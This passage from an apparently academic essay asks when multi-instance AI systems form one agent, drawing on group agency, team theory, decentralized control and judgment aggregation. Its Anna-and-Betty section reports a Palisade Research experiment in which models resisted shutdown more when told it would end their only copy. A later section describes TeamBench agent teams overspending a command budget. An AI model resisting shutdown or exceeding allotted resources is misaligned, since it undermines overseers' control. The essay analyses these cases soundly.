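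Under the repaired rule, sharing information could turn two agents into one. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, one subagent designs the bird and another designs the background, and the best choice for each depends on how the other chooses. Because neither sees what the other chose, they fail the condition and count as two agents, even though they share a goal. If the bird's designer could see the finished background, it would only have to match it, regardless of how the other subagent had chosen it, so the mutual dependence would disappear.

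### Anna, Betty and their copies

Arbel and colleagues want to count agents so that the law can deter AI systems from causing harm. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law needs to tell them apart. In a second version, both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna then confesses to everything Betty has done so that Betty can carry on, and she may give Betty her property so that no court can seize it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one.

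Their general principle is to look for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They liken it to John Locke's approach to personal identity, on which mental states belong to one thinker if they tend to interact as a single mind's states do. The two ideas can conflict. The second pair of twins share an aim, but they might live in different countries and never communicate. They would then count as one agent by their aims but two by how their mental states interact.

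Identically worded instructions also don't guarantee that two instances share a goal. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Philosophers call such goals indexical because they refer to whoever has them. Two instances share a goal if each wants a bug fixed, but they are rivals if each wants to be the one that fixes it.

There is little evidence about which kind of goal AI systems have. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Arbel and colleagues see this as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to copies. But this information also makes the shutdown sound more serious, and the models may simply have responded to that.

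### Threads and a grove of aspens

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers draws the boundary around a conversation. He describes what a user talks to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, tied to a thread of memory based on that conversation. The prefix "quasi-" lets him set aside whether the beliefs are genuine. According to *Where is the Mind?*, he requires a quasi-agent to really process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation and form a unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires must also cohere and be the ones theorists ascribe to it.

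A thread can survive a switch from one model to another, because the new instance takes over the conversation so far. Each of the shop's subagents instead starts a new thread, because it begins with only a short instruction in an otherwise empty context. Writing to a common log does not merge the threads, since no instance takes over another's conversation.

How language models work offers some support for this boundary. A model passes information from earlier words to later ones through internal links that carry much more than the words themselves. *Where is the Mind?* calculates that in Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than today's leading ones, 64,000 such links feed into the prediction made at the 101st token. Two instances that share a file exchange only the text in it, so they are far less closely connected than the steps of one instance. This does not rule out group agency, because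 a company's employees also communicate largely through words.

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) challenges the assumption that AI systems divide into individuals the way humans do. Pando is a grove of aspens in Utah that looks like a forest but grows from a single root system, so it can be counted as thousands of trees or as one organism. In a human being, one body, one memory and one set of aims usually go together, so people rarely have to ask which of these defines the individual. In AI systems, they can occur separately. *Where is the Mind?* also allows that there may be no single correct way of counting.

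The answer therefore depends on the purpose, but some answers are still better than others. Deterring harm requires knowing which instances share a goal, and predicting whether a contradiction will cost the shop money requires knowing which instances draw on the same budget.

### Five systems

Suppose a thousand customers each talk to their own instance of the shop's assistant, and no instance can see what the others do. By most of the criteria, these are a thousand separate agents, because no common record guides them and telling one about a new refund policy does not affect the others. They might still count as one agent if, like the second pair of twins, they all want customers to be satisfied and do not mind which instance does it. They could also count as one under the causal test if it includes the training process, since a developer who retrains the model after the refund policy changes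 will alter every instance at once. But then the system that adapts includes the developer.

An orchestrator that uses its subagents like tools is an easier case. It asks for a list of every file that reads the price column, receives the list and decides what to do. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, repeat a warning from some researchers that many systems sold as multi-agent may lack genuine autonomy. When the subagents lack it, the orchestrator's beliefs and aims explain almost everything the system does. A subagent would return the same list whatever the orchestrator planned to do with it. The system is then one agent with tools, and calling it a group agent adds nothing to the explanation. Real subagents are often less passive. For example, the one that worked on the shop's checkout page read the code and formed its own view about the column.

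Peers that share a log and a goal are harder to classify because the log can serve very different purposes. If it only records which instance has claimed which task, it keeps the peers from taking on the same work. If it also contains the decisions they have reached, and every peer works from those decisions, it can serve as the group's beliefs and plans, and the group could then meet List's conditions. Rovane's standard also requires the peers to resolve contradictions in the log when they find them. Under the causal test, the peers merge into one agent because they share a goal, but for the reason given above, this result may be false if they cannot see enough of each other's work.

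Peers that share a log but have rival goals, like the two instances that worked for the buyer and the seller of a house, are not one agent under any of the criteria. Rivalry alone doesn't explain this, since List allows for bitter disagreement inside a group agent. A company's sales and safety departments may argue over every product, but the company has a procedure for reaching a decision that counts as its own. The buyer and the seller have no such procedure and can only agree or walk away.

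In a voting ensemble, five instances separately judge whether the column is safe to delete, and the software deletes it if at least three say yes. The majority's verdict is a reasonable candidate for the belief of the whole, and it predicts what the system will do better than any one vote does. If someone warns all five about the tax reports, the majority's verdict will probably change, and so will the system's action. But a single vote leaves no lasting belief or plan. List's conditions would be easier to meet if the software recorded each verdict and later votes had to take it into account. Rovane's conditions would still not be met, because counting votes doesn't make the verdicts consistent with one another, and majority verdicts can be contradictory even when each voter's judgments are consistent.

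The table shows whether each system as a whole counts as one agent. The verdicts are inferences from the criteria, whose proponents mostly had other cases in mind.

| System | List and Pettit's conditions | Rovane's commitment | Dennett's prediction test | Causal test | Shared bundle of beliefs and desires | Chalmers's threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that never communicate | No | No | No | No, unless training counts | Only if shared aims are enough | No |
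| Orchestrator with tool-like subagents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, each subagent has its own thread |
| Peers with one log and one goal | If the log guides them | If they resolve contradictions | Often | Yes, perhaps wrongly | Yes, if their beliefs fit together | No |
| Peers with one log and rival goals | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Voting ensemble | If verdicts guide later votes | No | Yes | Yes, in a coarse model | If the voters share their aims | No |

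A developer could change several of these verdicts without modifying the model. Requiring the instances to follow the log, or adding an instance to resolve contradictions, would move the peers in the third row from "perhaps" to "yes" on two of the criteria.

### Agency without a shared experience

Unity of agency is about how a system's beliefs, aims and actions fit together. It doesn't settle whether the system is conscious, or whether its experiences, if it has any, belong to one subject. Rovane deliberately separates unity of agency from unity of consciousness, since her group persons do not need a common stream of experience. Arbel and colleagues count agents by their behaviour and set consciousness aside.

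In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2016) also treats group consciousness as a further question and approaches it through integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. A firm's forecasts and profit targets may be enough to make it an agent, but they would not settle whether it is conscious.

If Jonathan Birch is right, any subject of experience in a language model would be something other than the agent that carries out the shop's currency project. *Where is the Mind?* reports his view that the only plausible candidates for consciousness in these models are the hardware that runs the model and a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A forward pass is far too short to carry out the project, and one machine may be working on many unrelated projects at once.

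### Counting coherence twice

Several of these criteria already include coherence. Arbel and colleagues look for coherent bundles, and Chalmers lists coherence among his requirements. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) requires an agent to be internally consistent. It measures this by putting the same question to a system in several wordings and calculating the proportion of pairs of answers that agree. If three of five wordings produce the answer "safe to delete" and two produce "unsafe", four of the ten pairs agree and the score is 0.4.

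If a low coherence score meant that a system was not an agent, "agents are coherent" would be true by definition, and no observation could count against it. The claim that agents come under pressure to become coherent would have an even bigger problem, because there would be no incoherent agents for the pressure to act on. Reasoning about a multi-instance system would also be circular, since people would call it one agent because it was coherent and expect it to be coherent because it was one agent.

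The best reply is that agency requires some coherence, but far less than expected utility theory demands. A system whose beliefs had no connection with its actions would not be an agent on any of the criteria. But the coffee drinker with circular preferences about sugar is obviously an agent, and so are people who misjudge probabilities. They are coherent enough for others to make sense of what they do, even though their contradictions could cost them money. Coherence pressure can therefore act on something that is already an agent and make it more coherent. This reply fits List's account well, since he presents certain conditions of rationality as something a group agent needs to function well.

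The causal test only partly avoids the problem. Its definition mentions only adaptation, but Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method identifies the right agents assumes that every agent maximises expected utility in every decision. Under weaker assumptions, the method still finds the decisions but may also identify some that don't exist.

Even if everyone accepts the distinction between a little coherence and a lot, a harder problem remains, because an observer can hide incoherence by choosing where to draw an agent's boundary. If fifty of a hundred instances consider the deletion safe and the other fifty consider it unsafe, an observer who groups instances by agreement will find two perfectly coherent agents but learn nothing about whether agents tend to be coherent. An observer can also hide incoherent preferences by interpreting them generously. The cycle among the currency libraries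 disappears if the observer decides that the system wants speed when it compares A with B and a good licence when it compares B with C.

The remedy is to set the system's boundary by something other than coherence, such as a shared budget or a record that binds every instance, and then test coherence on decisions that weren't used to set the boundary. For example, in the AI-run corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose, a digital certificate would determine which acts belonged to a corporation, whether or not its goals were coherent. Their prediction that competition would favour corporations with coherent goals is therefore not true by definition and could turn out to be false.

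## When a team with shared information decides like one agent

Suppose a shared budget sets the boundary of the shop's system, so that all four instances belong to it whatever they believe. We can then ask whether the system makes the decisions that a single agent in charge of everything would make. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this question in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members share a goal but have different information. Each member acts on its own information, and their shared payoff depends on everyone's actions.

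This case is favourable for a multi-instance system because it assumes no disagreement about values or initial probabilities. Even so, a team can fall well short of a single agent.

### Two members doing their best

In the shop, the database subagent and the checkout subagent must each write prices in a new format or an old one. The new format is better, but the code works only if both subagents use the same format. The table shows the team's payoff.

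| | Checkout uses new | Checkout uses old |
|---|---|---|
| **Database uses new** | 10 | 0 |
| **Database uses old** | 0 | 6 |

If either the checkout or the database subagent uses the old format, the other does best to use it too, because the team then earns 6 instead of 0. Both can therefore settle on the old format. Neither can then improve the result by switching alone, even though the team earns 6 instead of 10.

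Control theorists call such a pair of strategies person-by-person optimal. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, describe the usual way to find one. The procedure starts with a guess, lets one member at a time switch to its best reply, and stops when nobody can improve the result alone. They note that the outcome is not, in general, the best for the team. If both subagents start with the old format, the procedure stops immediately.

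This can happen even if both subagents are coherent. If the database subagent thinks the checkout subagent will use the new format with probability $p$, the new format has an expected utility of $10p$ and the old one $6(1-p)$, so it should choose the new format only if $p$ is above 3/8. A subagent that puts $p$ at 0.3 maximises expected utility by choosing the old one. A single agent in control of both subagents would not need to estimate $p$. It would compare 10 with 6 and choose the new format.

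### A coordinator who reads only the common notes

Writing "use the new format" in the shared notes would solve this problem. The problem gets harder when the subagents have private information. Suppose each one searches its own part of the code for scripts that can read only the old format. If either finds one, using the new format is worth nothing. Each subagent finds such a script with probability 0.1 in a recent code base and 0.3 in an ageing one, independently of the other subagent. Both subagents know from the notes which kind of code base it is, but neither can see what the other finds.

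Nayyar and colleagues solve problems of this kind by imagining a coordinator who knows the common information and nothing else. The coordinator cannot simply tell each subagent which format to use, because the right choice may depend on what the subagent finds. So the coordinator gives each one a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible private observation. In symbols,

$$(\Gamma^1,\Gamma^2)=d(Y^*), \qquad U^i=\Gamma^i(Y^i),$$

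where $Y^*$ is the common information, $d$ is the coordinator's strategy, $\Gamma^i$ is the prescription for subagent $i$, $Y^i$ is what that subagent privately observes and $U^i$ is what it does.

With two possible findings and two formats, there are four prescriptions: always use the new format, always use the old one, use the new one unless you find a script, and use the new one only if you find a script. Two subagents with four prescriptions each make 16 pairs. In the recent code base, the best pair has both subagents use the new format unless they find a script. Its expected payoff is

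$$0.9^2\times 10 + 0.1^2\times 6 = 8.16,$$

because the team earns 10 when neither finds a script, 6 when both do and nothing when only one does. In the ageing code base the same pair is worth 5.44, which is less than the 6 that the team gets by always using the old format. There the coordinator should tell both subagents to ignore what they find.

The coordinator compares 16 pairs for each kind of code base, or 32 in all. Without the coordinator, the team would have to compare complete strategies, each giving an action for every combination of notes and findings. Each subagent has 16 of these, which makes 256 pairs. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy open to the members matches one open to the coordinator with the same expected result, and vice versa, so the team can still find its best strategy this way.

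No member has to act as the coordinator, because the coordinator's choice depends only on information they all share. Each member can work out that choice and follow its own prescription. In this sense, the team is equivalent to a single decision-maker who chooses rules instead of actions.

The system's rules may then be coherent even when its actions are not. In the recent code base, the best pair of prescriptions produces mismatched formats 18% of the time. An observer who saw only the mismatch might conclude that the system had contradicted itself, although it was following the best available policy.

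The equivalent single agent, the coordinator, does not see both subagents' findings. An agent that did would earn 9.24 on average in the recent code base and 7.96 in the ageing one, compared with 8.16 and 6 for the coordinator. The subagents would gain the difference by telling each other what they found.

### A belief for the whole team

The full model covers teams that act repeatedly and add to a shared memory as they go. At each time $t$ the coordinator has a probability distribution

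$$\Pi_t = P(X_t, \mathbf{Y}_t, \mathbf{M}_t \mid C_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the world, $\mathbf{Y}_t$ and $\mathbf{M}_t$ are the members' private observations and private memories, and $C_t$ is the content of the shared memory. Nayyar and colleagues show that a member can act optimally using only its own observation, its own memory and $\Pi_t$.

This distribution is a good candidate for the belief of the system as a whole. It obeys the rules of probability by construction, and every member can calculate it. It may differ from what any member believes, because each member also has private information. In the shop, the subagents' estimates of whether the new format is safe will differ once one of them finds a script, but $\Pi_t$ stays the same until the finding reaches the shared memory.

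The method can be used when members share everything after a fixed delay, for example, or share at regular intervals, or share their actions but keep their observations private. According to the survey *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), researchers had used variations of the method for several such arrangements before Nayyar and colleagues generalized it. Carlini's compiler team came close to sharing at intervals, since each instance uploaded its work when it finished a task. If members share nothing, the coordinator has to fix every prescription at the start, and each member then acts only on what it observes and remembers itself.

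The reduction assumes that the members share one payoff and the same starting probabilities, know the rules by which information enters the shared memory, and remember everything in it. They must also agree on a policy beforehand, because "always new" and "always old" are each stable in the price table, and the payoff falls to zero if one member works out a different one from the rest.

Multi-instance systems often break these assumptions. If one instance has read a note and another has not, the note is private information, even if it sits in a shared folder. An instance that loses old text from its context no longer remembers everything the team shares. Instances with the same weights can also follow different policies, since they can sample different answers to the same planning problem. The simplest remedy is for the orchestrator to choose the prescriptions and write them into every subagent's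 instructions, for example "Use the new format unless you find a script that needs the old one."

### Bridge partners and the forgetful player

Game theorists have another way to model a team as one agent, which goes back to the analysis of bridge. In bridge, two partners play against another pair and share a score, but they may not show each other their cards. An analyst can treat the partnership as one player who looks at one hand, forgets it and then looks at the other.

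A player who forgets things it learned or did earlier has *imperfect recall*. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalence between such a player and a team to calculate strategies for team games.

The shop's subagents fit this picture well, because the system examines the database code in one context window and the checkout code in another that contains none of the first. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) treats one player as several "executive agents", so its criterion for perfect recall applies directly. The player has perfect recall if each executive agent, when its turn comes, knows at least what the earlier ones did and knew. A single instance working through a task in order roughly meets this condition until the software cuts its context. The checkout subagent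 doesn't, because it never learns what the database subagent read.

Forgetting changes what a player can achieve by acting at random. A player can randomise by drawing a complete plan once, before play begins (a mixed strategy), or by making an independent draw at each decision (a behavioural strategy). Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) gives a stronger form of the theorem, in which the equivalence holds only if the game has perfect recall.

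*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has a one-player example in which a forgetful player cannot get two of four outcomes half the time each by randomizing each choice independently. Suppose the player chooses left or right twice, forgets the first choice before making the second, and wants left-left half the time and right-right half the time. If the probabilities of choosing left are $p$ and then $q$, avoiding left-right requires $p(1-q)=0$. Since left-left must sometimes happen, $p$ cannot be zero, so $q$ must be 1. But then the second choice is always left, and right-right never happens. The player can solve the problem by tossing a coin before the first choice, with one plan for heads and another for tails.

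Carminati and colleagues explain that a team using a mixed strategy coordinates before the game, while in a behavioural strategy each member randomises alone. The difference matters when the team has an opponent. Suppose two instances each hold half of a backup and must store both halves on the same one of two servers, while an attacker who knows their strategy wipes one server. If the instances toss one secret coin beforehand to choose the server, the backup survives half the time. If each tosses its own coin, they choose the same server only half the time, and the attacker wipes that server in half of those cases, so the backup survives a quarter of the time. No other pair of independent probabilities guarantees more.

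Language model instances randomise in the weaker way by default, because each one samples its output separately. They can do better if their instructions include the result of a shared random draw, but in the backup example this advantage disappears if the attacker can read those instructions.

### Two copies and two tasks

Without an opponent, a team with a fixed payoff doesn't need to randomise, since some deterministic plan is at least as good as any random one. But the best plan may require the members to behave differently, which is a problem if they are identical.

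Suppose two copies of a model start from the same prompt and face two tasks, writing tests and writing documentation. The team succeeds if the copies choose different tasks. If both follow the same deterministic rule, they always make the same choice and fail. If each tosses a fair coin, they succeed half the time, which is the best that identical, independent choices can do. If a bias in the model makes each copy pick tests with probability 0.9, the success rate is $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%. With ten copies and ten tasks, fair and independent draws give every copy a different task about once in 2,750 attempts.

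Zhang, Combes and Yang study this problem in general in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) and mention copies of one AI model as an example. They point out that a random number visible to every copy does not help on its own, because identical copies use it to make the same choice. It does help if the copies have labels, because copy 1 and copy 2 can then pick tasks from different places in one randomly ordered list and never pick the same one. An orchestrator supplies such labels whenever it gives its subagents different instructions.

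Copies without labels can divide tasks by repeated random choice. In a method called musical chairs, each copy picks a task at random, keeps it if no other copy picked it, and draws again otherwise. With two copies and two tasks, the chance that they are still colliding halves with every round and falls below one in a thousand after ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that identical users cannot beat this rate in the equivalent case without noise. The method depends on copies noticing collisions, so no number of rounds will solve the problem if a copy gets the same feedback whether or not another copy has chosen its task.

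A shared claim list always works if the store accepts only one claim per task, as git did for Carlini's instances. They could divide tasks as a single agent would because ordinary software put their claims in order. Without that software, having the same weights would have made dividing the tasks harder.

### The cost of finding the best plan

The coordinator shows that a best joint policy exists, but finding it can be extremely hard. The main result dates from the early 2000s. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied how hard it is to tell whether any policy can earn a given expected reward over a fixed number of steps in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They compared one agent that sees the whole situation, one that sees part of it, and several that each see a different part.

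| Who decides | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | A computer can solve it in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Exact methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Two or more agents with separate partial views | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method can exist, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time |

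Exponential growth in $n$ looks like $2^n$, and doubly exponential growth looks like $2^{2^n}$. For $n=5$ these are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a grid so large that nobody could write out its squares in reasonable time. Each of two agents sees the position of one square and names a tile for it. They avoid a penalty if their two tiles could belong to a single correct tiling. Neither agent knows which square the other sees, so their answers must fit together for every pair of squares. That requires both to follow the same complete solution, and deciding whether one exists is the hard problem.

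Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is just as hard for three or more agents who would always know the full situation if they pooled their observations. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief state, and notes that a channel that makes all observations public turns the problem back into a single-agent problem.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. This doesn't contradict the claim that a team with shared information can decide like one agent, because allowing agents to communicate is weaker than making everything public. If messages are limited or carry a penalty, the agents still have to work out which ones are worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein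 also identified easier classes, including some in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the situation, and gave fast exact methods for two useful kinds of goal-directed problem.

The imagined coordinator still faces the difficulty, because the number of prescriptions grows very fast. An instance with ten separate yes-or-no findings has 1,024 possible private observations. With only two actions to choose from, it has $2^{1024}$ possible prescriptions, a number with 309 digits.

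Carminati and colleagues meet the same obstacle in team games. They convert a team into a single player with perfect recall, but the new game may be exponentially larger than the original. A more compact version has a size of at most about

$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of positions in the original game, $b$ is the largest number of options at any decision and $k$ measures how much the teammates' information differs. With two options per decision, each step up in $k$ triples the bound. Treating a team as one player is therefore cheap when the members know nearly the same things and very expensive when they don't.

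These worst-case results show that a better model cannot be counted on to find the ideal joint plan for an arbitrary task. They don't show that choosing a price format is hard. Developers can make the problem smaller by giving instances parts that barely interact, as Anthropic advises, or by publishing design decisions that all instances must follow, as Cursor does. A single agent with a partial view also has to approximate on large problems, so a real team should be compared with an agent that approximates too.

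### Situations that look the same

Computing power can't make up for a missing fact that the decision depends on. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a recent preprint from the company Tote AI, makes this precise in its Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem. The paper uses "coherence" in its own sense, to mean that separate views and actions fit together in one valid state of the world.

Let $\Omega(x)$ be what a decision-maker observes when the world is in state $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of actions that are valid in that state. Several states may produce the same observation $y$. A rule that always chooses a valid action exists if and only if

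$$\bigcap_{x\,:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x)\neq\emptyset \quad \text{for every observation } y.$$

A rule can always give a valid action exactly when all the states that look the same have at least one valid action in common. A rule assigns one action to each observation, so that action must be valid in every state that produces the observation. Conversely, if every observation has such an action, the rule can assign it.

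In the price example, when the database subagent finds no script, the right format depends on what the checkout subagent finds. Both should use the new format if the checkout subagent also finds no script, and the old format if it finds one. The database subagent cannot tell which is the case, so it cannot guarantee the right choice. But the theorem is about guarantees, which an agent that maximises expected utility does not need. The coordinator's policy still earns 8.16 on average in the recent code base.

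One message from the checkout subagent would solve the problem, because the two subagents' combined observations are enough to determine which situation they are in. But if the only script that needs the old format is on the owner's laptop, where neither subagent can look, no messages between them will reveal it. Heng proves as a corollary that agents that only talk to each other cannot learn anything that their combined observations did not already contain.

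If $k$ states look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, no random policy can guarantee success with probability above $1/k$. The guarantee can be higher when states share valid actions. For example, suppose three states look the same, and the valid actions are $a$ and $b$ in the first, $b$ and $c$ in the second, and $a$ and $c$ in the third. Every fixed choice fails in one state, but choosing uniformly at random among the three actions succeeds two-thirds of the time in each.

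Heng tested the $1/k$ limit on 40 tasks built around a log of 60 events, in which three teams made, reversed and reapplied changes to one setting. The model, gpt-6-sol, had to name the current version. It was right in all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model was right in 12 to 17 tasks, depending on how long it reasoned. Adding a verifier or taking a majority vote of five samples did no better. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40. The hidden-event tasks were designed to be impossible to solve reliably, so the result mostly confirms that reasoning, checking and voting did not find an accidental clue.

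In a repeat with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6 right, far fewer than guessing would give, because it nearly always assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing. Copies that share such a habit would agree on the same wrong answers.

### A budget of twenty commands

A team can also fail when its members can see the information they need. In Heng's example, two agents share a budget of 10. Each correctly sees that nothing has been spent and decides to spend 6, which is within the limit. Together they spend 12, because neither checked their combined spending.

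Heng looked for this failure in TeamBench, a benchmark that divides work among a planner, an executor and a verifier. In one task the whole team could run 20 commands. Ordinary teams went over the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. Showing every agent the live count cut the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When the software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. The teams made about as much progress on the task as before, with an average partial score of 0.874 against 0.860.

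Splitting the budget into 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also worked. No team exceeded the budget in five runs, and the average score was 0.960. Heng warns against drawing strong conclusions from that higher score, because the two setups also differed in another check. A guard also has to count the resource that the agents use up. In an earlier trial, a guard made no difference because it counted something else.

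Heng concludes that showing everyone a number does not make anyone responsible for it. That is a reasonable reading of the four overspending teams, but the example of two agents spending 6 each doesn't fully explain them. Those two agents overspend because neither sees the other's spending. Agents that take turns and see an up-to-date total could stop at 20, so a team that goes past 20 is either acting on counts that change before its commands run or failing to follow the rule. Heng accepts that when a team's combined observations contain the deciding fact, the team fails because of its procedure, not because success was impossible.

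The experiment is small, with five runs per condition, one model and one task for the budget result. Even so, the difference between a visible count and an enforced one is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance (Heng gives $p=0.024$). But stopping at exactly 20 commands does not in itself make a system more of a single agent. The software refused between 1 and 32 further commands in each enforced run, so the instances were still trying to run more commands than the team's budget allowed.

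## Whether coherent parts make a coherent whole

The results on teams assume that all members share one payoff and start from the same probabilities. If each instance instead has its own coherent judgments, probabilities and preferences, and the system has to combine them into one set to act on, the combined set can be incoherent even if no instance has made a mistake.

### Three checks before a merge

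Three instances check a change to the shop's code that relies on an outside package, or dependency. They all agree to merge the change if and only if the dependency is safe and the tests suffice. They then vote on whether the dependency is safe, whether the tests suffice, and whether to merge the change.

| | The dependency is safe | The tests suffice | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instance 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
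| **Instance 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Instance 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance follows the rule, but the majority judgments together break it, because the system has now recorded that both conditions are met and that the change should not go ahead.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and show that it can affect any group that votes on connected questions. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different one, so a two-to-one majority accepts each condition, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

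### Why a different vote count does not help

It might seem that a better voting rule would fix this. List and Pettit prove that none can, if the rule has to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of coherent individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their judgments with each other.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

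A set of judgments is coherent here if it is complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The theorem applies to any group of two or more that has to judge two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. No rule that meets the theorem's three conditions always gives such a group a coherent set of judgments.

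The three code checks show why. "The dependency is safe", "the tests suffice" and "these are not both true" each have exactly two supporters. Under anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, and under systematicity, propositions with equal support must get the same verdict. The system therefore has to accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept the negation of the third, which is that the dependency is safe and the tests suffice. This implies the first two propositions, which it did not accept.

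This argument applies equally to a two-thirds rule or a rule that follows the minority, because nothing in it depends on majorities. It does require the questions to be connected. If the instances voted only on the dependency and the tests, no two verdicts could contradict each other. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) works out, under various conditions, which sets of propositions allow a group to decide each one separately.

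### What orchestrators, premises and logs give up

A system can get coherent judgments by giving up one of the conditions, and common designs already do.

An orchestrator that decides for itself violates anonymity. If instance 2 is the orchestrator, the record contains its judgments that the dependency is safe, the tests do not suffice and the change should wait. The record is coherent because instance 2's judgments are coherent. List and Pettit also consider a weaker authority who intervenes only when the votes conflict.

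A premise-first rule gives up systematicity. The instances vote on the dependency and the tests, and the software infers from those votes whether to merge. The change then goes ahead although two of the three instances oppose it. In the pay example, the same rule imposes a sacrifice that nobody wants. Logic doesn't determine which propositions are the premises. An instance with strong evidence that the change is dangerous could start from "do not merge" and infer that one of the conditions must be false.

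Suppose the instances vote on one question at a time, and the log rejects any verdict that contradicts earlier entries. If they vote on the dependency, then the tests, then the merge, the first two entries force the log to record "merge". If they vote on the merge first, the log records "do not merge". After it records the dependency as safe, it must record the tests as insufficient, although two of the three instances think they suffice. The log is consistent either way, but its contents depend on the order of the votes. This procedure also violates systematicity, because a verdict can depend on earlier entries as well as the votes on that question. If one instance can write the first entry without a vote, the procedure violates anonymity too.

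List and Pettit describe a political party in this position. Its members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September they have to vote on cuts to other spending. The party can change an earlier decision, but this is impossible with a log whose first entry always binds.

Groups can also avoid contradictions if their members' views are sufficiently aligned. List proved that majority voting is coherent if an odd number of members can be arranged in a row so that, on every proposition, all the yes votes are at one end. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. The three code checkers cannot be arranged this way, because their votes on the dependency and the tests put instance 1 in the middle, but instance 1 votes to merge and the other two vote against. Sharing more notes might align the instances' views, though List and Pettit are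 cautious about how reliably discussion produces agreement.

Finally, a group can leave some questions open. With $k$ propositions to decide, it avoids contradiction if it accepts only those that more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support. With three propositions, that is more than two thirds, so fewer than a third of the members reject any one accepted proposition. At least one member therefore accepts them all, and because that member is consistent, the accepted propositions are too. With three instances, all three would have to agree, and the log in the merge example would stay empty. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs near-agreement on everything may be unable to get anything done.

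### Rankings that go round in a circle

Majority votes can also turn coherent preferences into a cycle. Suppose three instances each rank the currency libraries A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each instance has ranked all three libraries coherently. So a cycle can arise without limiting each subagent to comparing one pair, as the earlier library example did.

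Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. With at least three options, any rule that turns every set of individual rankings into a collective ranking must sometimes override a unanimous preference, let the ranking of two options depend on how members rank other options, or simply copy one member.

Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. Suppose the instances score each library out of ten. A gets 8 for speed, 4 for its licence and 3 for small size. On the same criteria, B gets 5, 7 and 4, and C gets 5, 3 and 6. The totals are 15 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C, so B ranks first, then A, then C. Ranking by total can never produce a cycle, because each library has only one total.

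The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a coherent group has to do something like this. Suppose that all members agree on the probabilities, that each member and the group have coherent preferences, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then, for some weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$, the group's utility for any option $X$ is

$$U(X)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(X)+c,$$

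where $u_i(X)$ is member $i$'s utility for it. The theorem does not say what the weights should be. For a group of people that is a serious political problem, but the owner of a multi-instance system can simply choose them.

### When to average probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, which instances working from different contexts often lack. The simplest remedy is to average the instances' probabilities. An average of coherent probabilities is itself coherent, but updating it on new evidence can give a different result from updating each instance's probabilities first and then averaging.

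Suppose one instance gives a probability of 0.8 that nothing uses the old price column, and another gives 0.2. A test then produces a result that both instances agree is four times as likely if the column is unused. If the system averages the two probabilities first, it gets 0.5, and updating on the result brings that to 0.8. If each instance updates first, they reach about 0.94 and 0.5, which average about 0.72. The system's answer therefore depends on when it averages, even though the evidence is the same.

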